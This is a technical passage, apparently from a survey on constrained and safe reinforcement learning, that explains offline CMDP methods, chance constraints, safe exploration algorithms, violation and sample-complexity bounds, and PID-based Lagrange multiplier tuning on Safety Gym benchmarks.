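COptiDICE, the algorithm of Lee and colleagues, aims at a fixed limit $d$ instead of the baseline's cost. It adapts the linear programme for known CMDPs to stored data. Its unknowns are the ratios

$$w(s,a)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)},$$

where $\mu$ is the new policy's occupancy measure and $\mu_D$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, both scaled to add up to 1. If a pair makes up 2% of the data and the new policy should spend 6% of its time on it, then $w=3$. Return and cost become weighted averages over the recorded transitions, so the learner doesn't need to run the new policy to estimate them.

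The programme subtracts a penalty, with weight $\alpha$, for moving $\mu$ away from $\mu_D$. It also assigns a multiplier $\nu(s)$ to the flow equation of each state. The recorded next states take the place of the unknown transition probabilities. With the penalty used for tables of states, the best ratio has a simple formula:

$$w(s,a)=\max\Bigl(0,\;1+\frac{A(s,a)}{\alpha}\Bigr), \qquad A(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s).$$

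In this formula $\lambda$ is again the multiplier on cost. A pair with $A=0$ keeps its share of the data, a pair with $A=\alpha$ gets twice its share, and the policy drops any pair with $A\le-\alpha$. Pairs that never occur in the data get no weight. The remaining problem is a single convex minimisation over $\nu$ and $\lambda$. Common alternatives train a value estimate, a policy and a multiplier against one another, which Lee and colleagues consider unstable. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) makes a similar criticism of constraints-penalised Q-learning, another offline method.

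The weighted average cost is still biased by the selection effect, so COptiDICE replaces it with an upper bound. To compute the bound, it searches for the reweighting of the recorded transitions that maximizes the policy's cost while satisfying the flow equations and staying within a small KL divergence of the original data. COptiDICE then uses this bound to adjust the multiplier.

The tabular tests allowed a divergence of $0.1/N$, where $N$ is the number of recorded episodes. If we ignore the flow equations, this allowance raises the estimated cost by about $\sqrt{0.2/N}$ standard deviations of the weighted cost, which is 0.14 standard deviations for 10 episodes and 0.01 for 2,000.

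### Data from just inside and just outside the limit

Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 random CMDPs with a limit of 0.1 on the average cost per step and between 10 and 2,000 recorded episodes. The data-collecting policy had a target cost of 0.09 or 0.11. They too reported the results as curves:

| Method | Data at 0.09 | Data at 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the data-collecting policy | approaches that policy's return and cost | violates the limit |
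| Solve the linear programme for the estimated model | severe violations and no gain in return with very little data | severe violations |
| SPIBB with a multiplier | improves the return, but does not reliably meet the limit | severe violations |
| COptiDICE without the upper bound | improves the return, but does not reliably meet the limit | severe violations |
| COptiDICE | much stricter on cost, with a higher return than the linear programme or SPIBB | generally meets the limit, but loses return with very little data |

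Staying close to the data helps when the data are safe, because the learner avoids actions with unreliable estimates. When the data-collecting policy exceeds the cost limit, staying close to the data makes the learner more likely to exceed it too. In that case, only the upper bound on cost made a consistent difference. However, the curves show only mean costs, which can be within the limit even when some runs exceed it.

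The two studies also define safety differently: Satija and colleagues compare a policy's cost with that of the baseline, while Lee and colleagues compare it with a fixed limit. An exact copy of a baseline with a cost of 0.11 is therefore safe by the first standard but a violation by the second. Comparison with the baseline suits a hospital that wants to be sure of doing no worse than its doctors, while a fixed limit suits an engineer who must meet a regulation.

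Lee and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on four simulated control tasks, with five runs per setting. When 80% of the recorded episodes met the cost limit, COptiDICE met it more reliably than the other methods and got much higher reward than a policy that copied the data. Without the upper bound, it often exceeded the limit. On a walking robot, every method's cost rose as the share of safe episodes fell from 80% to 20%.

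### Enforcing a probability limit through the average cost

The datasets in both studies are small and cover some actions much better than others. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) avoids the uneven coverage by sampling the same number of next states for every unknown state-action pair. It limits the probability of a costly run instead of the average cost.

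One synthetic test has eight states in a row, with a safe and a risky action in each. The safe action gives a reward of 0.45 and leads to a bad state with probability 0.002. The risky action gives a reward between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the state, but leads to the bad state with probability between 0.014 and 0.040. Visiting the bad state has a cost of 1 and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.95, a visit at step $t$ has a discounted cost of $0.95^t$, which is above 0.5 up to step 13. The probability of a discounted cost above 0.5 must be at most 13%, so the agent may enter the bad state by step 13 in at most 13% of runs.

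A standard CMDP method can keep the probability of a discounted cost above 0.5 at or below 0.13 by limiting the expected discounted cost to $0.13\times0.5=0.065$. This follows from Markov's inequality, which is tight only if every run above 0.5 is barely above it and all other runs cost nothing. Here most visits to the bad state happen early and cost about 0.8, so a limit of 0.065 allows them in only about 8% of runs.

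The direct method of Lu and Yi computes the violation probability itself. It adds the remaining cost budget to the state and works backwards through the time steps to find the probability that the budget runs out. At each step it uses the worst transition probabilities that are statistically compatible with the samples. The resulting bounds hold for all policies at once with high probability, so they remain valid for a policy that the learner picks after seeing the data. The expected-cost method in the comparison used the same kind of worst-case bound.

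Lu and Yi repeated the test 150 times for each sample size. Either method could decline to return a policy if it found none that it could certify:

| Samples per state-action pair | Runs in which the expected-cost method returned a policy | Runs in which the direct method returned a policy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 30 |
| 5,000 | 111 | 150 |
| 10,000 or more | 150 | 150 |

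Every policy that either method produced met the true probability limit. At 8 million samples per pair (128 million in total), the expected-cost method had a mean return of 3.91 and the direct method 4.40. The best deterministic policy also has a return of 4.40, to two decimals.

The agent earns a return of 3.908 by taking the risky action in the first, second and sixth states. It then enters the bad state in about 7.7% of runs, far below the permitted 13%. Taking the risky action in the seventh state instead of the sixth would earn 3.924 at an expected cost of 0.064, still within the limit, but the statistical margin apparently ruled this out even with 8 million samples.

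Both methods chose among the 256 deterministic policies, which puts the expected-cost method at a disadvantage because the optimal policy for a CMDP is usually randomised. But this explains only a small part of the difference. Solving the linear programme with the true probabilities and a limit of 0.065 gives a randomised policy with a return of about 4.00, still well below 4.40.

The loss from using the average cost varies widely between problems. In a second test, a battery in a simulated power network had to limit the probability of overloading the lines. The expected-cost method, this time with randomisation, earned only 0.2% less than the direct method. But it returned no policy with 10,000 or fewer samples per state-action pair, while the direct method returned one in 59 of 60 runs with 1,500 samples per pair.

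The direct method found its policies by checking every candidate, 256 in the first test and 145 in the second. One of Lee and colleagues' random CMDPs, with 50 states and four actions, has about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies, too many to check one by one. Lu and Yi's theorem shows how much data is enough to certify a good policy, but it assumes a planner that can find one.

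## Exploring an unknown CMDP within its limits

A learner with neither stored data nor a simulator can only find out what an action costs by trying it. If the cost is high, the learner may already have broken its limit. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee that it will never violate a constraint while exploring an unknown CMDP.

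What a designer can ask for depends on where the learning takes place:

- **A good final policy.** Violations during training don't count. This suits training in a simulator.
- **A small total violation during training.** Violations may happen, but each one adds to a bill. This suits a factory that pays for wear.
- **No violation in any episode.** This suits a robot that learns among people, and it requires prior knowledge, such as a policy that the designer already knows to be safe.

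### Optimism about reward, caution about cost

Exploration algorithms usually use confidence intervals, ranges that contain the true value with a chosen probability. In a version of the earlier machine with only one fast setting, that setting again causes wear half the time, and the slow setting is harmless. The wear limit is 0.3 per use, so the best policy uses the fast setting 60% of the time. The operator doesn't know the probability of wear and has to estimate it.

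In 100 trials, the operator sees wear 42 times. A standard 95% interval extends $\sqrt{\ln(2/0.05)/(2\cdot100)}\approx0.136$ to either side of the estimate. What happens next depends on which value the operator plans with:

| Assumed probability of wear | Use of the fast setting | True expected wear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (lower end) | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.42 (estimate) | 71% | 0.36 |
| 0.56 (upper end) | 54% | 0.27 |

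Planning with the upper end of the interval is the same as tightening the limit by the estimation error. The *estimated* wear may then be at most $0.3-0.54\times0.136\approx0.227$, which keeps the true wear within 0.3 whenever the interval contains the true probability. This sacrifices some reward, but the loss shrinks as data accumulate. After 10,000 trials with an estimate of 0.5, the operator could use the fast setting 58% of the time.

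For rewards, a learner usually assumes the highest plausible value. It then either earns that reward or collects data that correct the mistake. Wendl and colleagues cite a 2022 algorithm called DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), which combines optimism with pessimism and has guarantees of safety and optimality for small tables of states.

Cautious exploration requires some prior knowledge of what is safe. Before the first trial, the upper end of the interval is 1, so the operator can safely use the fast setting 30% of the time, but only because the slow setting is known to cause no wear. If the wear of both settings were unknown, the operator couldn't certify any policy as safe.

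Some algorithms are optimistic about cost as well. One reason, given by HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, is that the estimated model may have no feasible policy even though the real CMDP has one. Their algorithms therefore search over policies and plausible transition probabilities together, using an extended linear programme whose variables are also indexed by the next state. This search almost always finds a policy, but it may exceed the true cost limit while the estimates are still poor.

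### Regret and violations that cancel

Two sums measure performance during learning. If the learner follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its regret and cumulative violation after $K$ episodes are

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(V_r^*-V_r(\pi_k)\bigr) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(V_c(\pi_k)-d\bigr).$$

If a sum grows more slowly than $K$, its average per episode tends to zero or below. Theorems for most primal-dual algorithms bound these sums, in which a safe episode can offset an unsafe one.

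Both sums can be zero even when the learner often breaks the limit. Suppose the machine that needs rest has a limit of 5, and the learner alternates between always running it, at a cost of 10, and always resting it, at a cost of 0. The average cost is 5 and the average return is 5.53, the constrained optimum. After 1,000 runs, both sums are zero because the positive and negative differences cancel, but the learner has broken the limit by 5 in 500 of those runs.

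The strong versions of the two sums replace every negative term with zero. In this example, the strong violation is 2,500 and keeps growing in proportion to the number of runs. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that algorithms based on linear programming already had bounds without cancellation in 2020. Lagrangian algorithms lacked such bounds because their policies oscillate.

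Müller and colleagues gave the first such bound for an efficient primal-dual algorithm. Their algorithm uses the regularised updates that make the last iterate converge, but with optimistic estimates in place of the unknown values. Each estimated reward gets a bonus that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of visits to that state and action. The entropy term needs its own bonus because the policy's future randomness also depends on the unknown transitions.

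With high probability, the primal-dual algorithm's strong regret and strong violation both grow at most as $K^{13/14}$, or about $K^{0.93}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound on its average violation per episode therefore shrinks as $K^{-1/14}$, so halving it takes $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as many episodes. The linear-programming algorithms have a bound of $K^{1/2}$, so halving their bound on average violation takes only four times as many episodes. But they solve a linear programme in every episode, whereas the primal-dual algorithm only has to evaluate its current policy.

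The theorem also implies that the share of episodes that exceed a limit by $\epsilon$ or more is at most of the order of $K^{-1/14}/\epsilon$. To keep most episodes within the original limit, a designer can tighten it by about $K^{-1/28}$. Even with a million episodes, this tightening is about 0.6, ignoring constant factors, so the result is more useful as a proof that the share of violations tends to zero than as a guide to how much to tighten the limit.

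Müller and colleagues tested the algorithm on a random CMDP with five states, five actions and episodes of five steps. They set the constraint reward to one minus the reward, plus a little noise, because the two would hardly have conflicted if drawn independently. They chose each method's setting from six candidates and averaged the results over five runs.

The ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout the experiment, although it scored better than the regularised version when violations could cancel out. The regularised version's oscillations died down. Changing the ordinary algorithm's learning rate made it oscillate faster or slower but did not make the swings smaller. The plots use settings chosen by experiment, because the benefit of regularisation takes many episodes to appear with the theorem's settings.

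### How much data a strict limit needs

When only the final policy matters, researchers measure how many samples an algorithm needs to find it. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may fall short of the best return by up to $\epsilon$ and exceed the limit by up to $\epsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may still fall short of the best return by up to $\epsilon$ but must not exceed the limit. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) uses both definitions for CMDPs with linear features.

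HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues study relaxed feasibility with episodes of $H$ steps and $N$ cost limits. Their simulator-based algorithm succeeds with probability $1-\delta$ after

$$\frac{256}{\epsilon^2}\,|S|^2|A|H^3\,\ln\frac{12(N+2)|S||A|H}{\delta}$$

samples. For a grid with nine states, four actions, ten-step episodes, one limit and $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$, this is almost 100 billion. Extra limits add little, because $N$ appears only inside the logarithm: going from one limit to 100 raises the number by 30%.

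The factor $|S|^2$ comes from the proof, which has to bound the estimation error for all policies at once. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, reduce it to $|S|$. Their algorithm samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transitions and solves a series of ordinary MDPs, one for each value of the multiplier. It rounds the multiplier to a finite grid, so the proof can use sharper bounds for ordinary MDPs. For discounted problems, the number of samples is, up to logarithmic factors,

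$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}\;\text{ (relaxed)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\zeta^2}\;\text{ (strict)},$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest possible Slater constant. The relaxed count matches the known lower bound for MDPs without any constraint. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the strict count, so no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems.

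A rough argument explains the difference. To guarantee it meets the limit, the learner tightens it by some $\Delta$ and estimates costs to within $\Delta$. Tightening lowers the best return by up to about $\lambda^*\Delta$, and the multiplier $\lambda^*$ can be as large as $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. To lose no more than $\epsilon$ in return, the learner needs $\Delta\approx\epsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. Replacing $\epsilon$ with this smaller error in the relaxed formula gives the strict one.

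The strict count is therefore larger by a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$. For the machine with $\gamma=0.9$, this factor is 4 when the limit is 5 and 10,000 when the limit is 0.1. But these are worst cases for a given $\zeta$. The machine's true multiplier is 0.895 whatever the limit, so tightening a limit of 0.1 to 0 would lose only 0.09 of return. The worst-case formula gives a margin of just 0.001 for a loss of 0.1.

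A user does not need to know $\zeta$ in advance, because the method of Vaswani and colleagues can estimate it to within a factor of 2 with about $|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ extra samples. If $\zeta$ is zero, the strict bound is infinite, but the relaxed result of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues still applies because it assumes only that a feasible policy exists.

The same pattern holds in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens the limit by $\epsilon\zeta/32$ for long-run averages, and the number of samples needed again grows as $1/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) removes the simulator, so the learner has to start each episode from the beginning. The learner then needs about $|S||A|H^3/\epsilon^2$ samples for relaxed feasibility and $|S||A|H^5/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$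 for strict feasibility. The problem is therefore no harder without a simulator, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues returns a mixture policy, so even under the "strict" requirement the limit holds only on average over the random draw of a policy. For the machine with a limit of 5, nearly half of the draws could produce a policy that always runs the machine, and the mixture would still count as having zero violation.

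### Zero violation with a single policy

The conservative primal-dual method of Bai and colleagues, described earlier, avoids the draw because it averages occupancy measures and returns one policy. It tightens the limits by a margin of

$$\kappa=\frac{2C}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{m\,|S||A|\ln(|S||A|)}{T}},$$

where $m$ is the number of limits, $T$ the number of samples and $C$ a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Costs here are discounted averages per step. The margin shrinks at the same rate as the learning error, so it always covers that error, and it lowers the best achievable return by at most $\kappa$ divided by the Slater constant.

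The resulting guarantee is in expectation over training runs, so it would still hold if half of the runs ended slightly above the limit and half ended further below it. An engineer who trains only once would want a bound that holds with high probability.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on a queue that holds up to five customers. The controller sets the probability of serving a customer and the probability of a new arrival. It has to keep the queue short without letting the average service probability exceed 0.3 or turning too many customers away. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps each, with $C=0.02$.

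With the margin, the average constraint values ended strictly within their limits, and the reward was about the same as without it. The margin was tiny. By the formula, $\kappa$ is about 0.0075, which lowers the cap on the service probability from 0.3 to about 0.299. Because the researchers chose $C$ themselves, the test is better evidence for using a margin than for the formula that sets its size.

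### Budgets and bad states on small grids

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues compared their simulator-based algorithm with an online version, which re-estimates the model before each episode and follows the policy that the extended linear programme returns. An agent had to cross a grid of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 cells within a fixed number of steps, for a reward of 1. Its moves sometimes failed, and its moves to the right were limited. Another 3-by-3 grid instead required the expected number of visits to one "bad" cell to be zero. This cell was tempting because an agent could leave it more reliably than the other cells.

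Averaged over 25 runs, both algorithms reached the optimal return in every grid. The online version did consistently better with fewer samples, in both return and constraint violation. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues attribute this to the online learner mostly visiting states that matter to a good policy, while the other algorithm samples every state and action equally.

The grid with the bad cell is a useful test because its Slater constant is zero, so the theory for strict feasibility doesn't cover it. An optimistic learner, which assumes the lowest plausible cost, will enter the bad cell until it has enough evidence against it, so optimism is unsuitable when a single visit would destroy the robot.

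### Expanding a region that is known to be safe

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, don't allow the agent to visit an unsafe state even once. Every state it visits must have a safety value $g(s)$ of at least $h$. The agent doesn't know $g$ or the reward, but it starts in states known to be safe and knows exactly where each move leads. The method also assumes that the safety value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

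The agent can judge a state before entering it if the safety value changes smoothly, by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the value at one state is at least $l$, then at distance $D$ it is at least $l-LD$, and the agent may go there if this bound is still at least the safety threshold $h$. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and its uncertainty from nearby measurements, supplies $l$. The agent also needs a safe way back, since it could otherwise get trapped on a flat spot surrounded by cliffs.

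The algorithm, SNO-MDP, first visits the most uncertain states from which the safe region might grow. Once the region is settled, the algorithm stays inside it and maximises an optimistic estimate of the reward.

Mapping the whole region can waste time, so Wachi and Sui add an early stop. The agent plans as if every uncertified state that might be safe had its highest plausible reward and every certified state had its lowest. If the best plan still stays in the certified region, more mapping can't lead to a better one, so the agent stops. A more practical variant also weighs each uncertified state by the probability that it is safe, but loses the guarantee of near-optimal reward.

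In the first test, on random grids of 20 by 20 cells, the agent could measure its own cell and the neighbouring ones. SNO-MDP reached the reward of an agent that knew everything from the start. The second test used real elevation data from Mars on a grid of 40 by 30 cells, where slopes above 25° counted as unsafe:

| Method | Reward, relative to full knowledge | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, practical early stop | 0.81 | 0 |
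| SNO-MDP, early stop | 0.78 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP, no early stop | 0.49 | 0 |
| Earlier method that seeks reward while expanding | 0.59 | 0 |
| Earlier method that only expands | 0.34 | 0 |

No method took an unsafe action in either test, so the comparison is how much reward each gave up to explore safely. Without the early stop, SNO-MDP earned less reward than an older method that had no guarantee of near-optimal reward. Safety depends on the assumptions. If the terrain drops more sharply than the smoothness constant allows, the agent may certify an unsafe cell as safe.

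### Falling back on a safe policy

A robot's moves are rarely predictable enough for this approach. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, allows for unknown and noisy dynamics, but it starts from a complete policy that is already safe. This prior policy can come from a simulator or stored data, and it may earn little reward.

During an episode, SOOPER keeps a running total of the discounted cost. Before each action, it adds a cautious estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes that action and then follows the prior policy. If the sum is below $d$, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over.

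Suppose the machine has a cost limit of 5, the model is exact, the learned policy always chooses to run, and the prior policy always rests. The rule allows six runs and then forces three rests, each followed by a step of cooling. It allows another run at the thirteenth step, and after that the machine mostly rests. The cost ends just below 5, and the return equals the optimum of 5.53 to two decimals.

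SOOPER adds a penalty to the estimated cost wherever its model is uncertain, so it falls back to the prior policy earlier. It trains the learned policy inside the model, where an episode ends as soon as the fallback would occur, with a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the prior policy would still collect. This rewards safe behaviour that outperforms the prior policy. A bonus for visiting uncertain states drives exploration, so the robot needs no separate mapping stage.

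Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and the regret after $N$ episodes is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$. $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics, and it grows with $N$. The bound is useful only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which requires very smooth dynamics.

The proof also assumes Gaussian noise, a model with reliable error bars, and known bounds on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change. The prior policy must meet the limit under every model that is plausible at the start. Its remaining cost from every state must also be no higher than that of the optimal policy. Always resting the machine meets this condition, but a prior policy that is safe only from the usual starting states might not.

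In the experiments, an ensemble of neural networks replaces the idealised model, and the disagreement between the networks replaces the error bars. Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators with the wrong dynamics, then continued training under the right ones, on five tasks with five random seeds each. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks, and on each it matched or beat every other method that also did so. The other methods included CRPO and a primal-dual method, neither of which guarantees safety during learning. SOOPER also stayed within its limits when it learned from camera images, and when its prior policy was learned from two million stored transitions.

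These costs are averages over 128 runs of each policy, so single runs may have exceeded the limit. In the hardware test, a remote-controlled car that was controlled at 60 decisions per second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout training.

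## Simulated-robot benchmarks and the tuning of the multiplier

A robot's state is continuous, so no linear programme can supply the true optimum. Researchers who train neural-network policies under cost limits therefore compare them with one another on shared simulators. OpenAI released one such suite, Safety Gym, in 2019, and Safety-Gymnasium succeeded it in 2023. Many of the methods tested on these suites adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training, and much recent work concerns how to adjust it.

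### From a CMDP to a robot in an arena

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the Safety Gym tasks, in which a robot crosses an open floor to reach a goal, often with hazards in its way.

| Part of the CMDP | Its form in Safety Gym |
|---|---|
| State | readings from a coarse, lidar-like sensor that detects the goal and the hazards, plus the robot's own joint positions and speeds |
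| Actions | movements of a robot, from the simple "Point" to the four-legged "Doggo" with 12 joints |
| Reward | a little for moving towards the goal and a lot for reaching it, after which a new goal appears |
| Cost | incurred on contact with a hazard, which need not slow the robot down |
| Starting distribution | a new random layout of hazards in every episode |
| Horizon | 1,000 steps |
| Cost limit | chosen by the experimenter, for example 25 or 50 per episode |

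Each task's name combines the robot, the job and the difficulty level, which sets the density and type of hazards. In DoggoGoal2, for example, the Doggo robot has to reach goals at level 2. The sensor is too coarse to distinguish all layouts, so its readings are not a complete Markov state. Stooke and colleagues therefore use a network with memory.

Their limit applies to the undiscounted cost of an episode. If each step on a hazard adds 1 to this cost, a limit of 25 lets the robot spend up to 2.5% of its time on hazards, on average over episodes.

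Safety-Gymnasium has similar navigation tasks. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses four of them (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), all with the Point robot. It also uses four velocity tasks, in which a simulated robot must run forward as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit. The robots in these tasks have one leg, two legs, four legs or the shape of half a cheetah.

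Papers usually report the mean return and mean cost of an episode at the end of training, averaged over several random seeds. Some also report how often and by how much the cost exceeded the limit during training.

### Judging a policy without the true optimum

On a simulated robot, an experimenter can't compute a policy's exact cost and has to estimate it by averaging over sampled episodes. If the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 30, an average over 20 episodes has a standard error of 6.7, which is more than a quarter of a cost limit of 25. The learning algorithm also has to rely on this noisy estimate.

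The optimality gap is also unknown. If a method earns a return of 5 at a cost of 24, nobody knows whether the best policy within the cost limit would earn 5.1 or 50. Experimenters can only compare methods with one another, and all of them may be far from the optimum. When a method exceeds the limit, they also can't easily tell whether the algorithm failed or no policy can meet the limit.

Running time limits how many times an experiment can be repeated. A run in the study by Spoor and colleagues took about 23 hours on one processor core, compared with a few seconds for a pit grid.

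### PPO with a Lagrange multiplier

Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in the comparison that accompanied Safety Gym in 2019. CPO builds the cost limit into every policy update and is much harder to implement. Joshua Achiam, who had introduced CPO two years earlier, helped run the comparison.

The usual Lagrangian baseline modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training neural-network policies. PPO reuses each batch of data for several gradient steps. To keep the policy close to the one that collected the data, PPO removes the incentive for large changes. If the earlier policy gave a good action a probability of 0.20, raising that probability to 0.24 improves PPO's objective, but raising it further does not.

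OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, explains how to add a cost limit:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average episode cost $V_c$.
2. Update the multiplier to $\max\bigl(0,\,\lambda+\eta\,(V_c-d)\bigr)$, where $\eta$ is its learning rate.
3. Take several gradient steps to raise

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min\bigl(qA_r,\;\mathrm{clip}(q,0.8,1.2)\,A_r\bigr)-\lambda\,qA_c\Bigr].$$

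Here $q$ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and $A_r$ and $A_c$ are its estimated advantages for reward and cost. The factor $1/(1+\lambda)$ keeps a large multiplier from causing huge policy steps. This version doesn't clip the cost term, so lowering the cost can still move the policy far from the old one. Stooke and colleagues clip both terms.

The results depend on the starting value of $\lambda$ and on $\eta$. OmniSafe warns that the agent may earn little reward if these values are large and may exceed the limit if they are small.

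### Why the multiplier overshoots

The update in the second step adds up all past excess costs, a method control engineers call integral control. The sum grows as long as the cost is above the limit, so the multiplier peaks only when the cost has already come down to the limit. The same lag causes the cycle in the two-armed bandit.

Stooke and colleagues add two terms. Let $\Delta_k=V_c(\pi_k)-d$ be the current excess. Their multiplier is

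$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\bigl(0,\;K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\partial_k\bigr),$$

$$I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+\Delta_k),\qquad \partial_k=\max\bigl(0,\,V_c(\pi_k)-V_c(\pi_{k-1})\bigr).$$

This is a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) rule. The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, even when the cost is below the limit, and ignores falling costs. With $K_P=K_D=0$, the update reduces to the ordinary rule.

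The costs in the following example are invented. The limit is 25, $K_I=0.01$, $K_P=K_D=0.02$, and the cost before the first update was 60.

| Update | Cost | Excess | $I$ | $\lambda$, integral only | $\lambda$ with proportional term | $\lambda$ with both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 35 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 55 | 30 | 65 | 0.65 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 45 | 20 | 85 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
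| 4 | 30 | 5 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 20 | −5 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 15 | −10 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 20 | −5 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 30 | 5 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

The integral multiplier peaks at the fourth update, when the cost is almost back at the limit. With the proportional term, the multiplier starts high and is already falling by then. At the seventh update the cost is within the limit but rising, and the derivative term raises the multiplier before the cost exceeds the limit. In real training the costs would respond to the multiplier, so each rule would produce its own sequence of costs.

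For a policy with a single parameter $x$ and very small steps, integral and proportional control together give

$$\ddot x+\bigl(A+K_P\,(V_c')^2\bigr)\,\dot x+K_I\,V_c'\,(V_c-d)=0, \qquad A=-V_r''+\lambda V_c''.$$

Dots are derivatives with respect to training time and primes are derivatives with respect to $x$. This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the cost back to the limit, and the middle term acts as friction. In the two-armed bandit, return and cost are both linear in the probability of the costly arm, so $A=0$ and the ordinary rule has no friction. The proportional term adds friction that is never negative. A quadratic penalty on the excess cost, as in an augmented Lagrangian, has a similar effect but also adds a term that can be negative.

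### PID control in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks when they used the ordinary rule for updating the multiplier. On DoggoButton1, adding a proportional term with $K_P=1$ removed the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 while keeping the return high.

Raising $K_I$ also shrinks the oscillations, but it lowers the return. On DoggoButton1 with $K_I=0.1$, the multiplier swung between extremes from one update to the next, so the policy kept switching between learning about reward and cost. With $K_I=0.001$ and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the policy could improve its reward at every update.

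Stooke and colleagues also summed the excess costs over all of training, counting updates below the limit as zero. This sum is the strong violation from the theory of exploration, but without discounting. They plotted it for four tasks, with four runs per setting. In all four, the proportional term lowered the sum for a wide range of $K_I$ values below 0.1. They claimed to have improved on the 2019 results and set a new state of the art.

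A second change makes the gains easier to transfer between tasks. Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the optimal $\lambda$ by 10, so the gains need retuning. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient at each update to match the length of the reward gradient. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, training then looked almost the same whether rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

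After this rescaling, $\lambda$ is no longer the amount of return that offsets one unit of cost. The reward and cost gradient terms have lengths in the ratio $1:\lambda$, so with exact gradients they can cancel only at $\lambda=1$. In practice, other values also produce intermediate policies, presumably because the gradient estimates are noisy and training stops before it converges.

### Twenty-five fixed multipliers

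Spoor and colleagues (revised March 2026) use this rescaling throughout. As a measurable substitute for the missing optimum, they trained PPO on each of the eight tasks with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the last. With ten seeds per multiplier, this took 2,000 runs. They used another 480 runs to compare three ways of setting the multiplier at two cost limits per task. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and the whole study used about 57,000 core-hours.

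For each multiplier, they plotted average return against average cost over the last 5% of training. The smoothed curve through the 25 points is an empirical Pareto frontier, which estimates the highest return available at each cost. Its slope estimates the shadow price of the cost limit.

The curves differ a lot. On Circle, the return rises steeply until the cost reaches about 20 and then flattens. On Button, the return rises at a nearly constant rate. On Hopper, the one-legged runner, the return rises steeply until the cost reaches about 25, more slowly until it reaches about 300, and then steeply again.

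The Hopper curve can't be the true frontier, because its slope increases again. When policies may randomise, the best achievable return is a concave function of the cost limit, so the true frontier's slope never increases as the limit rises. Training with fixed multipliers must therefore have missed better policies at intermediate costs.

Spoor and colleagues treat the steep parts of a curve as more restrictive, and conclude that the limits restrict the robot more in the velocity tasks than in the navigation tasks. But they also attribute the steeper slopes to the scale of returns and costs. Doubling every reward would double the slope without changing the problem, so slopes can be compared only within a task.

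### Gradient and PID updates at two limits

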